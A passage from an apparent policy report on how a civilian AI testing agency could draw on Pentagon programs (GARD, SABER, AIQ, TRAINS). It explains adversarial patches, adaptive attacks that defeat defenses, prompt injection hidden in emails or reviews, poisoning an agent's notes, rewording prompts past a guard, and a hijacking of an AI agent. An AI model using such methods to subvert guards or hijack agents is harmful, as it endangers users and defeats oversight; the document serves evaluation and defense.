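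The threat of such a penalty could also affect what companies tell the department. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would require a developer to tell the department when its model had evaded safeguards, even though the department had recently punished a supplier over an unrelated disagreement. Most companies would probably obey the law, but they might be slower to decide that a doubtful case was material. A civilian tester that buys nothing from the companies has less power over them, so they have less reason to hide bad news from it.

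The Pentagon's demands also affect which test results it considers good. The January strategy requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and a primary criterion for purchases is "objectivity", including the absence of what it calls ideological tuning. Suppose testers ask a model for help with 100 surveillance tasks, all lawful for the military, and it refuses 30. A military buyer might give it 70 percent. A civilian overseer worried about stalkers using the same abilities might give it 30 percent, counting only the refusals as successes.

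On many other questions, the Pentagon and the public want the same thing. The Pentagon has good reason to test whether a model invents facts, obeys instructions hidden in a document or leaks data, because those faults would harm its own people. CAISI could use these results with some confidence if it also received the prompts, the full answers and the number of attempts. With those records, it could also score refusals by its own standard.

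## DARPA's GARD program: measuring resistance to deliberate attack

Some of the tools in the CDAO's test libraries began in a DARPA research program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The program dealt with one kind of failure, in which someone alters an AI system's input to make it give a wrong answer. DARPA (2019) introduced GARD with the example of an altered stop sign that a person could still read easily, but that a self-driving car's software took for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign.

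DARPA's solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), offered to fund a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses against broad classes of attack, and a shared way to test those defenses. Researchers needed better tests. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote that same month, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), that most papers proposing a defense were soon shown to be wrong.

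### Why small changes can fool a classifier

A color picture of 300 by 300 pixels contains 270,000 numbers. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. Each weight is 0.001 in size, and a certain picture of a tank scores 2. If random noise moves every number up or down by 0.01, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.005. But if an attacker chooses the direction of each 0.01 change so that it lowers the total, the total falls by 2.7, and the classifier no longer reports a tank. Real networks are much more complicated, but many small changes can add up in a similar way.

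An attacker in the field usually can't edit the drone's pictures and has to alter the scene instead. According to *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), printing, sunlight and the camera all distort fine patterns, so a pattern that survives them is usually easier for people to notice. The typical result is a brightly colored printed patch. A patch can also affect how a detector labels objects some distance away, because detectors use an object's surroundings to recognize it.

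### The worst case in symbols

Researchers usually define resistance to attack by the worst result an attacker can cause:

R(θ) = E [ max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], where the maximum is over every δ in S

| Symbol | Meaning | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| x | An ordinary input | A picture from the camera |
| y | The correct answer | "Tank" |
| f_θ | The model, with trained parameters θ | The classifier |
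| δ | The attacker's change to the input | The altered pixels |
| S | The changes the attacker may make | Any change inside one small square |
| L | The loss, which is higher for worse answers | 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one |
| max | The highest loss any allowed change can cause | 1 if any patch in the square fools the classifier |
| E | The average over ordinary inputs and their correct answers | The average over the drone's usual pictures |
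| R(θ) | The average worst-case loss | The share of pictures on which some patch would succeed |

A defender tries to choose θ so that R(θ) is as low as possible.

S is the part of the threat model that defines what an attacker can change. In one common version, no pixel may change by more than a small amount. In the patch version, the attacker can use any colors but only within a limited area. A good result for one version may not apply to the other. In its solicitation, DARPA criticized a leading defense for protecting a model only against changes that were small by one particular measure.

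The earlier run of 300 trials averaged over random scenes, but this objective takes a maximum, so a single paint pattern that hides the tank counts as a failure. Testers cannot try every possible δ, so they search for a harmful one, and a better attacker might find one they missed. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

A mathematical proof could set a lower limit on a system's resistance to attack. According to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, a University of Maryland team in GARD planned to prove that certain attacks could not defeat its defenses. But Bruce Draper, who managed the program, said in 2023 that the practice of defending AI was still ahead of the theory. In an interview for Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, he compared it with encryption, where key length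 indicates how much security the user is getting, a measure that AI lacked.

Even the way testers combine results can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 pictures and another fools it on 40, including 10 of the same ones. A tester who counts only the stronger attack will report 60 percent accuracy. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on each picture, which lowers accuracy to 40 percent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends the second calculation.

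### Who built the tests

DARPA did not let any organization work on both the defenses and the testbed. It also had a separate government evaluator design the scenarios and run the evaluations. The program had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the defenses, while Two Six Technologies, IBM and the nonprofit research organization MITRE did most of the work on testing.

The main testbed was Armory, software that runs a model against an attack under set conditions and records the results. Draper said the team designed it for people who test AI systems, including systems they have bought. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) was mainly for developers, who could use it to try standard attacks and add defenses. ART existed before GARD, which expanded it, and many of Armory's attacks come from ART.

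Google Research added practice defenses with known flaws, which DARPA (2021) called "test dummies". A civilian agency could check its own testers the same way. If they cannot find the flaw in a defense that is known to be broken, their approval of a new defense is weak evidence that it works.

MITRE contributed APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Twenty volunteers took the photographs in public places, indoors and outdoors, in the summer of 2019. Braunegg and colleagues had designed the patches to make object detectors report things that were not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. When they pasted patches into digital pictures, those designed for one detector made it report the intended object 50 percent of the time. In the real photographs, they did so 17 percent of the time. Distance, light and camera angle probably explain some of the drop, but the patches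 were also smaller. They usually filled about 2 percent of a photograph, compared with 5 to 25 percent of a digital picture.

The attacker's knowledge of the model also made a large difference. The same printed patches never made a second detector report the intended object, though they caused some other false report in 15 percent of the photographs. A tester who tried only patches designed for another model would therefore have underestimated the danger from an attacker with a copy of the model being tested.

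Under its solicitation, GARD relied on published attacks. Teams could not develop new ones to advance their research, although the testbed's builders could adapt published attacks to new scenarios. This restriction probably kept a public program from giving real attackers new ideas, but it also meant that a defense could score well because nobody had yet published the attack that would defeat it.

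### One scenario, from threat model to score

One Armory scenario closely resembles the drone. A detector looks for common objects in simulated overhead pictures of a city, using color images and a depth sensor. Armory's *Scenarios* describes a threat model in which the attacker tries to make the detector perform worse by placing a patch, prepared in advance, in a marked area. The attacker cannot change anything else.

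Each picture contains a green screen and information about the lighting. The software replaces the green screen with the patch and makes the patch look like a printed object in the scene. This lets testers try a new patch against every defense without printing it or retaking the photographs.

The tester then runs the detector on the original pictures and on the attacked ones, with and without a simple defense. Armory's standard defense is image compression, which removes fine detail. The main score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall and precision. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives these results for the stronger of two attacks on 20 pictures:

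| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defense | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Compression | 0.70 | 0.16 |

Without the defense, the attack raised the share of objects the detector missed from 29 to 56 percent. False detections rose from about 3 per picture to nearly 30, so an operator would have had trouble finding the real objects among them.

The solicitation's main measure is the share of lost performance that a defense restores. It equals (M − P)/(N − P), where N is the score with no attack and no defense, P is the score under attack with no defense, and M is the score under attack with the defense. Here that is (0.16 − 0.14)/(0.66 − 0.14), or about 4 percent. For images, DARPA wanted more than 30 percent in the program's first phase, 70 percent in the second and 95 percent in the third.

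Compression was only a starting point for the teams to beat, so its low score doesn't mean that GARD failed. DARPA also measured each new defense against an existing one, using the ratio (M − P)/(B − P), where B is the existing defense's score under attack. The final target for images was 3. The ratio can mislead when the existing defense is very weak, because B − P is then tiny and the new defense looks enormously better.

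Compression did no better in a test with patches meant to make a detector report a chosen object. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger attack succeeded 99 percent of the time with or without compression.

### How a defense can pass the wrong test

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defense is complete, by someone who knows how the defense works. In an example with invented numbers, a classifier recognizes 90 of 100 tanks normally but only 10 when they carry a patch. Engineers add a filter that blurs each picture, and the classifier then recognizes 80 of the patched tanks. The filter has restored recognition of 70 of the 80 tanks that the patch had caused the classifier to miss, or about 88 percent.

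However, the attackers made those patches before the filter existed. When the testers show the attackers the filter and let them design new patches, the classifier recognizes only 20 tanks, so the filter has restored 10 of the 80, or about 13 percent. The first test accurately measured protection, but only against an enemy who never learns about the filter.

The GARD-funded paper *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern. It tested defenses on 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes and scored each defense by mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns show the results of applying DARPA's formula to those scores.

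| Defense | No attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Restored, fixed | Restored, adaptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 66% | 10% |
| Smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 68% | 9% |
| Training on attacked pictures | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 12% | 12% |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 88% | 86% |

A buyer who saw only the fixed test would have strongly preferred compression or smoothing to training on attacked pictures. Their advantage disappeared under the adaptive attack, where training restored slightly more. But training also lowered the score by almost nine points when nobody was attacking, so it was hardly a good choice either.

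Segment and Complete, the team's own defense, finds the patch and covers it before the picture reaches the detector. It lost only one point when the attack became adaptive. By this rough comparison it passed DARPA's second-phase target but not the final one. It also worked on 138 real photographs from APRICOT, where successful attacks fell from 11 to 3. These counts correspond to rates of 7.97 and 2.17 percent, but the sample is too small to support that precision.

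The larger doubt is that Liu and colleagues designed the adaptive attack on their own defense. They used the strongest attack they had found, but other researchers who did the same had overestimated their defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their developers. Its attacks still substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, and every developer who replied agreed that they worked. A good score from GARD's government evaluator would therefore be more convincing than the same score in a developer's paper.

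Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked against every defense. If they are right, a small agency would struggle to test models that change every few weeks. But *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that automatically adjusts its attacks to each defense. On 24 defenses, the tool found clearly stronger attacks than the leading automated test in 10 cases and did about as well or better in the rest. The comparison was only with other software, so it doesn't show that the tool can replace an expert. A tester could still run such a tool after every update and reserve experts for major changes.

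Image models remained vulnerable to attack after GARD. Segment and Complete worked less well against fainter patches. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) later showed that changes too small for people to notice could bring a detector's score close to zero in a simulator. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that visible patches still greatly reduce detectors' accuracy. Draper did not expect a perfect defense, despite the word "guaranteeing" in the program's name. He hoped developers would share tools, so that when someone defeated a defense, a better one could spread quickly.

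### What remained after GARD

DARPA requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the program's last year, and nothing for 2025. In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the program had given some of its tools to the CDAO. The CDAO could then adapt them for military use, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The tools needed some adapting because GARD was basic research and had excluded military systems and datasets.

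The transfer of Armory had begun the year before. Two Six Labs copied the software into the CDAO's JATIC program and developed it separately on a closed server, because the CDAO had not decided whether JATIC's code should be public. The company then proposed replacing the old public version with the new one under the same open license, according to its *Armory open-source strategy*.

IBM worked with JATIC on a version of ART called HEART, for uses such as drones and surveillance. HEART contains a subset of ART's methods and an interface for people who write little code. That could help a test office with few specialists, although someone still has to choose the right threat model. DARPA also intended the tools for civilian use from the beginning. Draper thought that regulators and insurers could use Armory's measurements to decide how much risk to accept from a system such as a self-driving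 car.

### Language models and agents

GARD did little with text. Every defense team had to work on still images, while text was optional. Draper also said that the program was about adversaries who make a system malfunction, and that harmful uses of a working system were a matter for policymakers. A jailbreak fits his definition of an attack, because it makes a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. But a model that helps a hacker who simply asks is working as built, so CAISI would have to measure that help in some other way.

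The small-change threat model also fits text poorly. A picture of a tank still shows a tank if no pixel changes by more than a barely visible amount, so the correct answer y stays the same. Text has no comparable measure of change that ensures the meaning stays the same. One of Armory's speech-recognition scenarios includes an attacker who wants a transcript with few wrong words but the opposite meaning. Changing "do not open the gate" to "do now open the gate" alters only one word in five. An attacker can also completely reword a forbidden request without changing its meaning.

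Someone attacking a chatbot can write anything that fits in the prompt and doesn't have to start from a benign input x, so a guarantee about small edits would offer little protection. The loss is also harder to define, because someone has to judge whether a long answer about chemistry is dangerous.

The patch threat model is more useful for agents, models that browse websites and carry out tasks. Someone who places a patch fully controls one part of a picture, much as someone who writes a hotel review controls one part of a web page. A tester could define S as any review of up to 200 words and set L to 1 if the agent sends the user's credit card number to a stranger. This gives a clear test of one kind of prompt injection. But an agent may visit 50 pages, and what it reads on one can affect which it opens next. The test would miss an attacker who spread instructions across several pages or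 caused a harm the tester hadn't included in L.

Recent work on language models has encountered GARD's problem with fixed attacks. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard, a separate model that checks what a web agent reads for malicious instructions. Training on a fixed set of attacks made the guard more resistant, but attackers can observe what it blocks and reword their prompts. So the developers added a stage in which an automated attacker looks for prompts that get past the guard, and the guard then trains on them.

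This is a sensible way to build a guard, but its value depends on how strong the automated attacker is. Tramèr and colleagues found that training an image model against a weak attack does not protect it from a stronger one, and the same is probably true here. The extra training also can't replace an adaptive test, because the guard keeps changing during training. Testers would still have to give new attackers time to study the finished guard.

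GARD's rules for testing need much less revision than its threat models. CAISI could state where an attacker can put text, show the attackers how the defense works, and count a task as a failure if any of their attempts succeeds. Showing attackers the defense would require the AI company's help. Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all 13 defenses, but a company may treat its filters as trade secrets. A tester who has to guess how a filter works will probably find fewer ways around it and score it too high.

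CAISI could use Armory now for models that interpret images or sound. To test a chatbot, it could reuse Armory's general design but would need new attacks and new ways to score the answers. Most of GARD's researchers worked at universities and companies, so CAISI could hire them directly and would not need to borrow many people from the Pentagon.

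## DARPA's SABER and AIQ programs: field red teams and mathematical guarantees

GARD's testers controlled the pictures, the patches and the attacker's access, so no one could tell from their scores what an AI system would do outside the laboratory. DARPA has since tried two nearly opposite approaches to this problem. In SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a red team attacks complete military systems in the field. In AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified), mathematicians look for conditions under which test results can predict, or even guarantee, how a model will perform on untested problems.

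An earlier DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, used some of each approach. It began in 2017 and developed assurance cases and run-time monitors for vehicles and aircraft that contain learning components. Researchers proved what they could about a design, then added software to monitor the system in use. On a drone, a monitor could hand control to a simple landing program if the scene differed too much from the training images. Engineers could also link the assurance case to the monitor, so that a claim about daytime flights would stop applying at dusk. This approach works best when the system has a safe fallback, such as landing, and less well for an AI agent whose actions can't be undone, such as sending an email.

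### Attacking more than the model

Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who managed SABER, thought researchers had paid too much attention to the model. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he named other places to attack, including the sensors, the data links and the surroundings. His slides for prospective contractors, Bastian (2025), *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, list eight points of attack. The examples below apply these to the drone and to a commercial agent that reads email and browses the web.

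| Point of attack | Drone | Commercial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, before training | Leave decoys where the drone collects training pictures | Publish false web pages that a developer will collect |
| Sensor | Shine a laser into the camera | Alter what the browser shows the agent |
| Link from sensor to storage | Corrupt pictures in transmission | Alter the records that a tool sends back |
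| Stored data | Relabel tanks as trucks | Add false entries to the agent's saved notes |
| Model | Change its parameters | Replace an update with a doctored one |
| Feed to the running model | Jam the video link | Block search results the agent needs |
| Queries to the model | Copy it by studying its answers | The same |
| Surroundings, during use | Put a patch on a tank | Hide an instruction in an email |

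Testing the model alone can overstate the danger. Suppose a patch fools the classifier in 90 percent of laboratory trials. In the field, the camera sees the patch at a suitable angle half the time, and the drone's thermal sensor fails to detect the attack in 30 percent of those cases. The attack then works 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 13.5 percent of the time. Testing the model alone can also understate the danger, because an attacker can try other routes. An attacker who tries three independent routes, each with a 13.5 percent chance of success, has about a 35 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

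SABER's attackers may combine printed objects, hacking, radio jamming and attacks designed for AI, but they must cause the failure through the system's AI. Under DARPA's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), they can hack a vehicle to steal its model's parameters and use them to design a better adversarial patch, but they can't simply take over the steering. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team's effectiveness depends partly on how much it degrades the decisions of a person supervising the system.

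### How the exercises work

Several contractors develop attacks, and another combines them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and federally funded research centers, then uses the toolkit against vehicles and drones that other research teams supply. The solicitation ruled out giving the attackers passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters in advance. DARPA later said it would also try giving them different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none.

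The two exercises each last nine months, with trials of about a week in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, a self-driving ground vehicle crosses rough terrain while the red team tries to lower its average speed. In the second, small rotary-wing drones fly reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to make them fail more often. The first trial in each exercise uses only existing attacks and provides a baseline.

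DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

Effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 12 miles per hour, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, the denominator is 0.5 and the score is 2.

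DARPA wants the score to rise 40 percent above the baseline, to 2.8 in this case, by the ninth month. The red team could reach that score by cutting T to 0.25 and C to 0.22 without slowing the vehicle further. Rewarding attacks that take fewer resources makes sense because an enemy is more likely to use them, but a commander would need to see the three numbers separately. The slides also call the reciprocal of the score a proxy for security risk, which is confusing because the reciprocal falls as attacks improve.

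The independence of the scoring is a bigger concern. The government team designs the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates the results, so it scores its own performance. GARD had a separate evaluator, and SABER could easily add one, perhaps from the operational test office, which Bastian named as a partner along with the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command.

DARPA planned a single 24-month phase, with four months of preparation before the exercises and two months at the end to write up the methods. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports contracts in February 2026 for BAE Systems ($3.9 million) and Lockheed Martin ($4.7 million). In May, Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to work with Scientific Systems Company to develop physical attacks.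 If the 24 months began in February, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and the second ends in November 2027.

DARPA does not appear to have published results from any trial as of December 2026, and it may never publish most of them. Participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. SABER does not fund work on defenses, although the red team will tell the systems' owners what it finds.

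### Would the red team's skills suit commercial agents?

A SABER veteran would probably be good at finding a route through a commercial agent's browser, saved notes and connected accounts, because military hackers know how to turn access to one part of a system into access to another. Skill with radio jamming and printed patches would be much less useful. The larger gap is in experience with language models, which DARPA excluded from SABER to concentrate on models that interpret sensor data. When a prospective contractor asked about experience in red-teaming language models, DARPA replied that some of it could probably transfer to SABER. Attack-planning skills from SABER likely transfer to language models too, but somebody who has spent two years fooling a vehicle's sensors may be no good at writing a prompt injection. CAISI would need to pair such a person with someone who knows language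 models well.

The cost and time measures would be worth copying. A hidden instruction that works on only one agent in 1,000 could still do harm, because an attacker could email it to a million agents at almost no cost.

A civilian red team could match SABER's skill more easily than its permission to attack. In SABER, the systems' owners agree to the attacks. A commercial agent's model may run on the developer's servers, its browser on a customer's laptop, and its tools on computers owned by an email provider and an airline. The developer's agreement with CAISI doesn't authorize anyone to break into the airline's computers, and doing so could be a crime. CAISI could instead use copies of these services on a closed network, such as a military cyber range. That would allow realistic attacks, though it might miss mistakes that real customers make when connecting the agent to their accounts.

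SABER's methods may also reveal less about untested systems than DARPA hopes. The slides argue that the ground vehicle and the drones differ enough in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement that attack methods that work on both should apply to new battlefield systems. That is a reasonable guess, but two kinds of system are weak evidence for it.

### What AIQ tries to guarantee

AIQ addresses the problem of using test results to predict how an AI system will behave outside the test. DARPA's program page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, criticizes current evaluations for giving AI systems quizzes designed for people, because a model may answer differently when a tester rewords the question. Patrick Shafto, the program's manager, wrote in the abstract of his July 2026 talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, that there was "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance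 in deployment".

DARPA's solicitation, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), distinguishes three levels of claim. The examples here imagine a model that answers questions about supply convoys.

| Level | Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problem | Results on tested questions predict results on very similar ones | The model will still get a fuel question right if someone rewords it |
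| Class of problems | Results predict performance across a whole region of related problems | The model will get at least 90 percent right on every type of convoy question |
| Natural class | A model's design determines which classes it suits | One design will handle convoy questions better than another, even before training |

A guarantee about a whole class of problems is a much stronger claim than a benchmark average. Suppose a benchmark has 900 questions about short routes and 100 about long ones. If the model gets 97 percent of the short-route questions right and 40 percent of the long-route ones, its average is 91.3 percent. A unit that plans only long routes would get 40 percent. The average is accurate for the benchmark's mix of questions, but a guarantee that covers every type could be no higher than 40 percent.

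A model can get a perfect score on a benchmark and still fail often on one type of question. Suppose a model correctly answers all 1,000 independent questions on another benchmark, with 20 questions on each of 50 types. By the rule of three, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the average failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. For one type chosen in advance, 20 right answers rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent at the same confidence level. If the tester wants to make a claim about all 50 types at once, a standard correction for the 50 chances of being wrong raises the limit to 29 percent for each type.

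Testers could ask many more questions, but the number of types grows quickly when questions combine several skills. A theory could help by showing how performance on one type constrains performance on another. A very simple theory might assume that a model gets each step of a calculation right 98 percent of the time and that its errors are independent. The model should then get about 67 percent (0.98²⁰) of 20-step problems completely right. Testers can check that prediction, and if it keeps holding, they can make cautious claims about longer problems.

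The same arithmetic can explain some gains in ability that look sudden. If accuracy on each step rises smoothly from 80 to 90 to 95 percent, the share of ten-step problems a model gets completely right jumps from 11 to 35 to 60 percent. The solicitation cites research that attributes such jumps to poor scoring. Scoring each step makes progress easier to predict, but overseers cannot ignore the all-or-nothing score, because a hacker still needs the whole attack to work.

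For specific problems, DARPA's target is a prediction within 5 percent of the actual test value. That would be useful for choosing between models but not enough for a job that can tolerate only one failure in 1,000, because a predicted success rate of 99.9 percent could meet the target when the true rate was 96 percent. A prediction that is usually close also does not guarantee any level of performance.

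### AIQ's results so far

AIQ has two 18-month phases. The first covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and the designs of models. Some teams develop theories, and others test them on open models such as Llama. Shafto reviewed progress "after one year" in a July talk, so the first phase probably ends around the start of 2027.

Kitware, which also works on SABER, has a $3.7 million contract to build AIQ's test software, MAGNET, which runs models on large sets of tasks and compares the results with a theory's predictions. According to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), its first paper from this work proposed "evaluation cards" that record details such as the claim under test and its limits. The workshop paper contributes a format for stating claims, but no guarantee about any model. Still, CAISI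 could use the cards now to make it harder for a company to revise its promises after a test.

The program also held a public workshop on its subject in Seoul in July 2026. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that several of the organizers came from AIQ and that the workshop accepted more than 100 papers. Shafto's talk there covered using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A checked proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that a hospital's questions meet those assumptions.

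DARPA does not appear to have released program-wide results for AIQ, such as how often its teams met the 5 percent target. It has made publication easier for AIQ than for SABER by encouraging open-source software and testing on open models. DARPA also said it would work closely with NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which would give CAISI a direct way to get the tools.

### How far guarantees reach

Other recent research gives a better idea of what such guarantees can cover, though it is unclear whether AIQ paid for any of it. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, start from a standard limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data:

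Gap ≤ Δ √[ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2m ]

Here m is the number of independent training examples, δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee is wrong, and Δ is the range of possible scores, which is 1 for accuracy. P(h) is a weight that researchers assign to each possible model h before seeing the data. They give more weight to models with short descriptions, so ln 1/P(h) is about 0.69 times the length of the compressed model in bits. A model that compresses to far fewer bits than there are examples cannot have memorized most of them, so it must have learned something more general.

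With 500,000 examples and a 5 percent chance that the formula's limit is wrong, a model that compresses to 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes, has a gap of at most 10 percentage points. But for a model with 4 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, or 64 billion bits in total, the formula limits the gap to about 21,000 percentage points. Mathematicians call such a limit vacuous, because accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points.

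Zhu, Alur and Kang found a way around this for a model of that size in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on problems whose answers a program can check. They then trained a second copy of the original to imitate the trained model, with changes small enough to fit in a few kilobytes. Only those changes count toward the description, because anyone with the original model can use them to reconstruct the second version (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026).

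In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed score was within 6 to 11 percent of the second version's training score and 9 to 51 percent above the original model's measured score. These results are impressive for a real model, but the guarantee applies only to new problems drawn from the same source as the training problems. It also covers only the compressed second version, so a company that sold the first version could not claim it. The formula also requires researchers to choose P(h) independently of the training problems, so the guarantee would not strictly hold if Qwen's developer had already trained the original model on some of them.

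Finzi and colleagues studied larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, but their guarantee covers how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, which is less useful. In one typical case, the model's average uncertainty on its training text is like choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens. For new text, the guaranteed upper limit is about 45, compared with 50,000 for a random guess. Encouragingly, the limits became tighter as models grew. However, predicting text well does not show that a model gives sound medical advice. The method also needs access to a model's parameters and training data, and Finzi and colleagues chose the Pythia models because both were public.

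No public guarantee yet covers the behavior of a frontier model in ordinary use. A University of Maryland announcement, *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, describes work on parts of such a guarantee, including consistent answers to reworded prompts and resistance to jailbreaks. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, one of the researchers, also worked on the Finzi paper. Even if larger models continue to have tighter limits, customers will keep asking questions that do not resemble the training data.

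Even then, these guarantees would not resolve CAISI's main concern, because they set a minimum for a model's performance and CAISI needs a maximum for its dangerous abilities. The AIQ solicitation mentions proofs that a model lacks an ability as a possible approach, but no such proof appears to exist for dangerous abilities in a frontier model.

A more practical use of mathematics is to guarantee something about the test. *DyePack* (2025) describes a way to detect models trained on a benchmark's questions. The benchmark's publisher adds questions with hidden patterns and links each pattern to a randomly chosen answer. A model trained on the benchmark tends to learn these links, but any other model can match them only by chance. With eight patterns and ten possible answers for each, a model that hadn't trained on the benchmark would match seven or more less than once in a million tries. CAISI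 could add such questions to any benchmark it publishes, without a company's permission or access to its model's parameters.

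## The TRAINS Taskforce: defense evaluators in civilian-led testing

CAISI already has a formal way to draw on Pentagon specialists. On November 20, 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. Members from defense, energy and other agencies help it test commercial models, whether or not their agencies plan to buy those models.

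### Who belongs

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names two Defense Department offices, the CDAO and the NSA, among the founding members. It does not mention DARPA or the operational test office. The other founding members were the Energy Department, with ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

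Each member agreed to lend expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Together they would develop new tests, assess risks and hold red-team exercises. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The Pentagon's advantage is clearest in conventional military capabilities, since few civilians could judge whether a model's plan for attacking an air base would work. But that subject may have become a lower priority. It is not among the examples NIST now gives of the risks CAISI will focus on, which are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, though the list is not exhaustive.

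The taskforce has no evident powers of its own. CAISI signs the agreements with companies and leads the testing, while taskforce members can take part and give feedback.

### From agreement to feedback

Evaluating an American company's unreleased model starts with the company's consent. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving the institute access to new models before and after public release, according to THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The terms of access can therefore change with the administration as well as the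 company.

The next step is access to the model or product. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer to carry out tasks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's team studied an early version to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released one. The team found two new security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which uses prompt injection to take control of an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

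Testers also need versions of a model with fewer safeguards, because refusals can hide what it can do. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of 100 dangerous questions with its safeguards off and 3 with them on. Someone who stole it or found a new jailbreak could get the other 57 answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave government testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on how the safeguards worked. Testers could also see the scores that the company's filters gave each attempt, so they could tell when an attack was getting closer to success, which an adaptive attack requires.

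Models tested with "reduced safeguards" can still have some safeguards in place. For its July 2026 report on a Chinese model, CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison. It turned off their system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, but not the refusals the companies had trained into the models, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The American models' scores could therefore understate what they can do.

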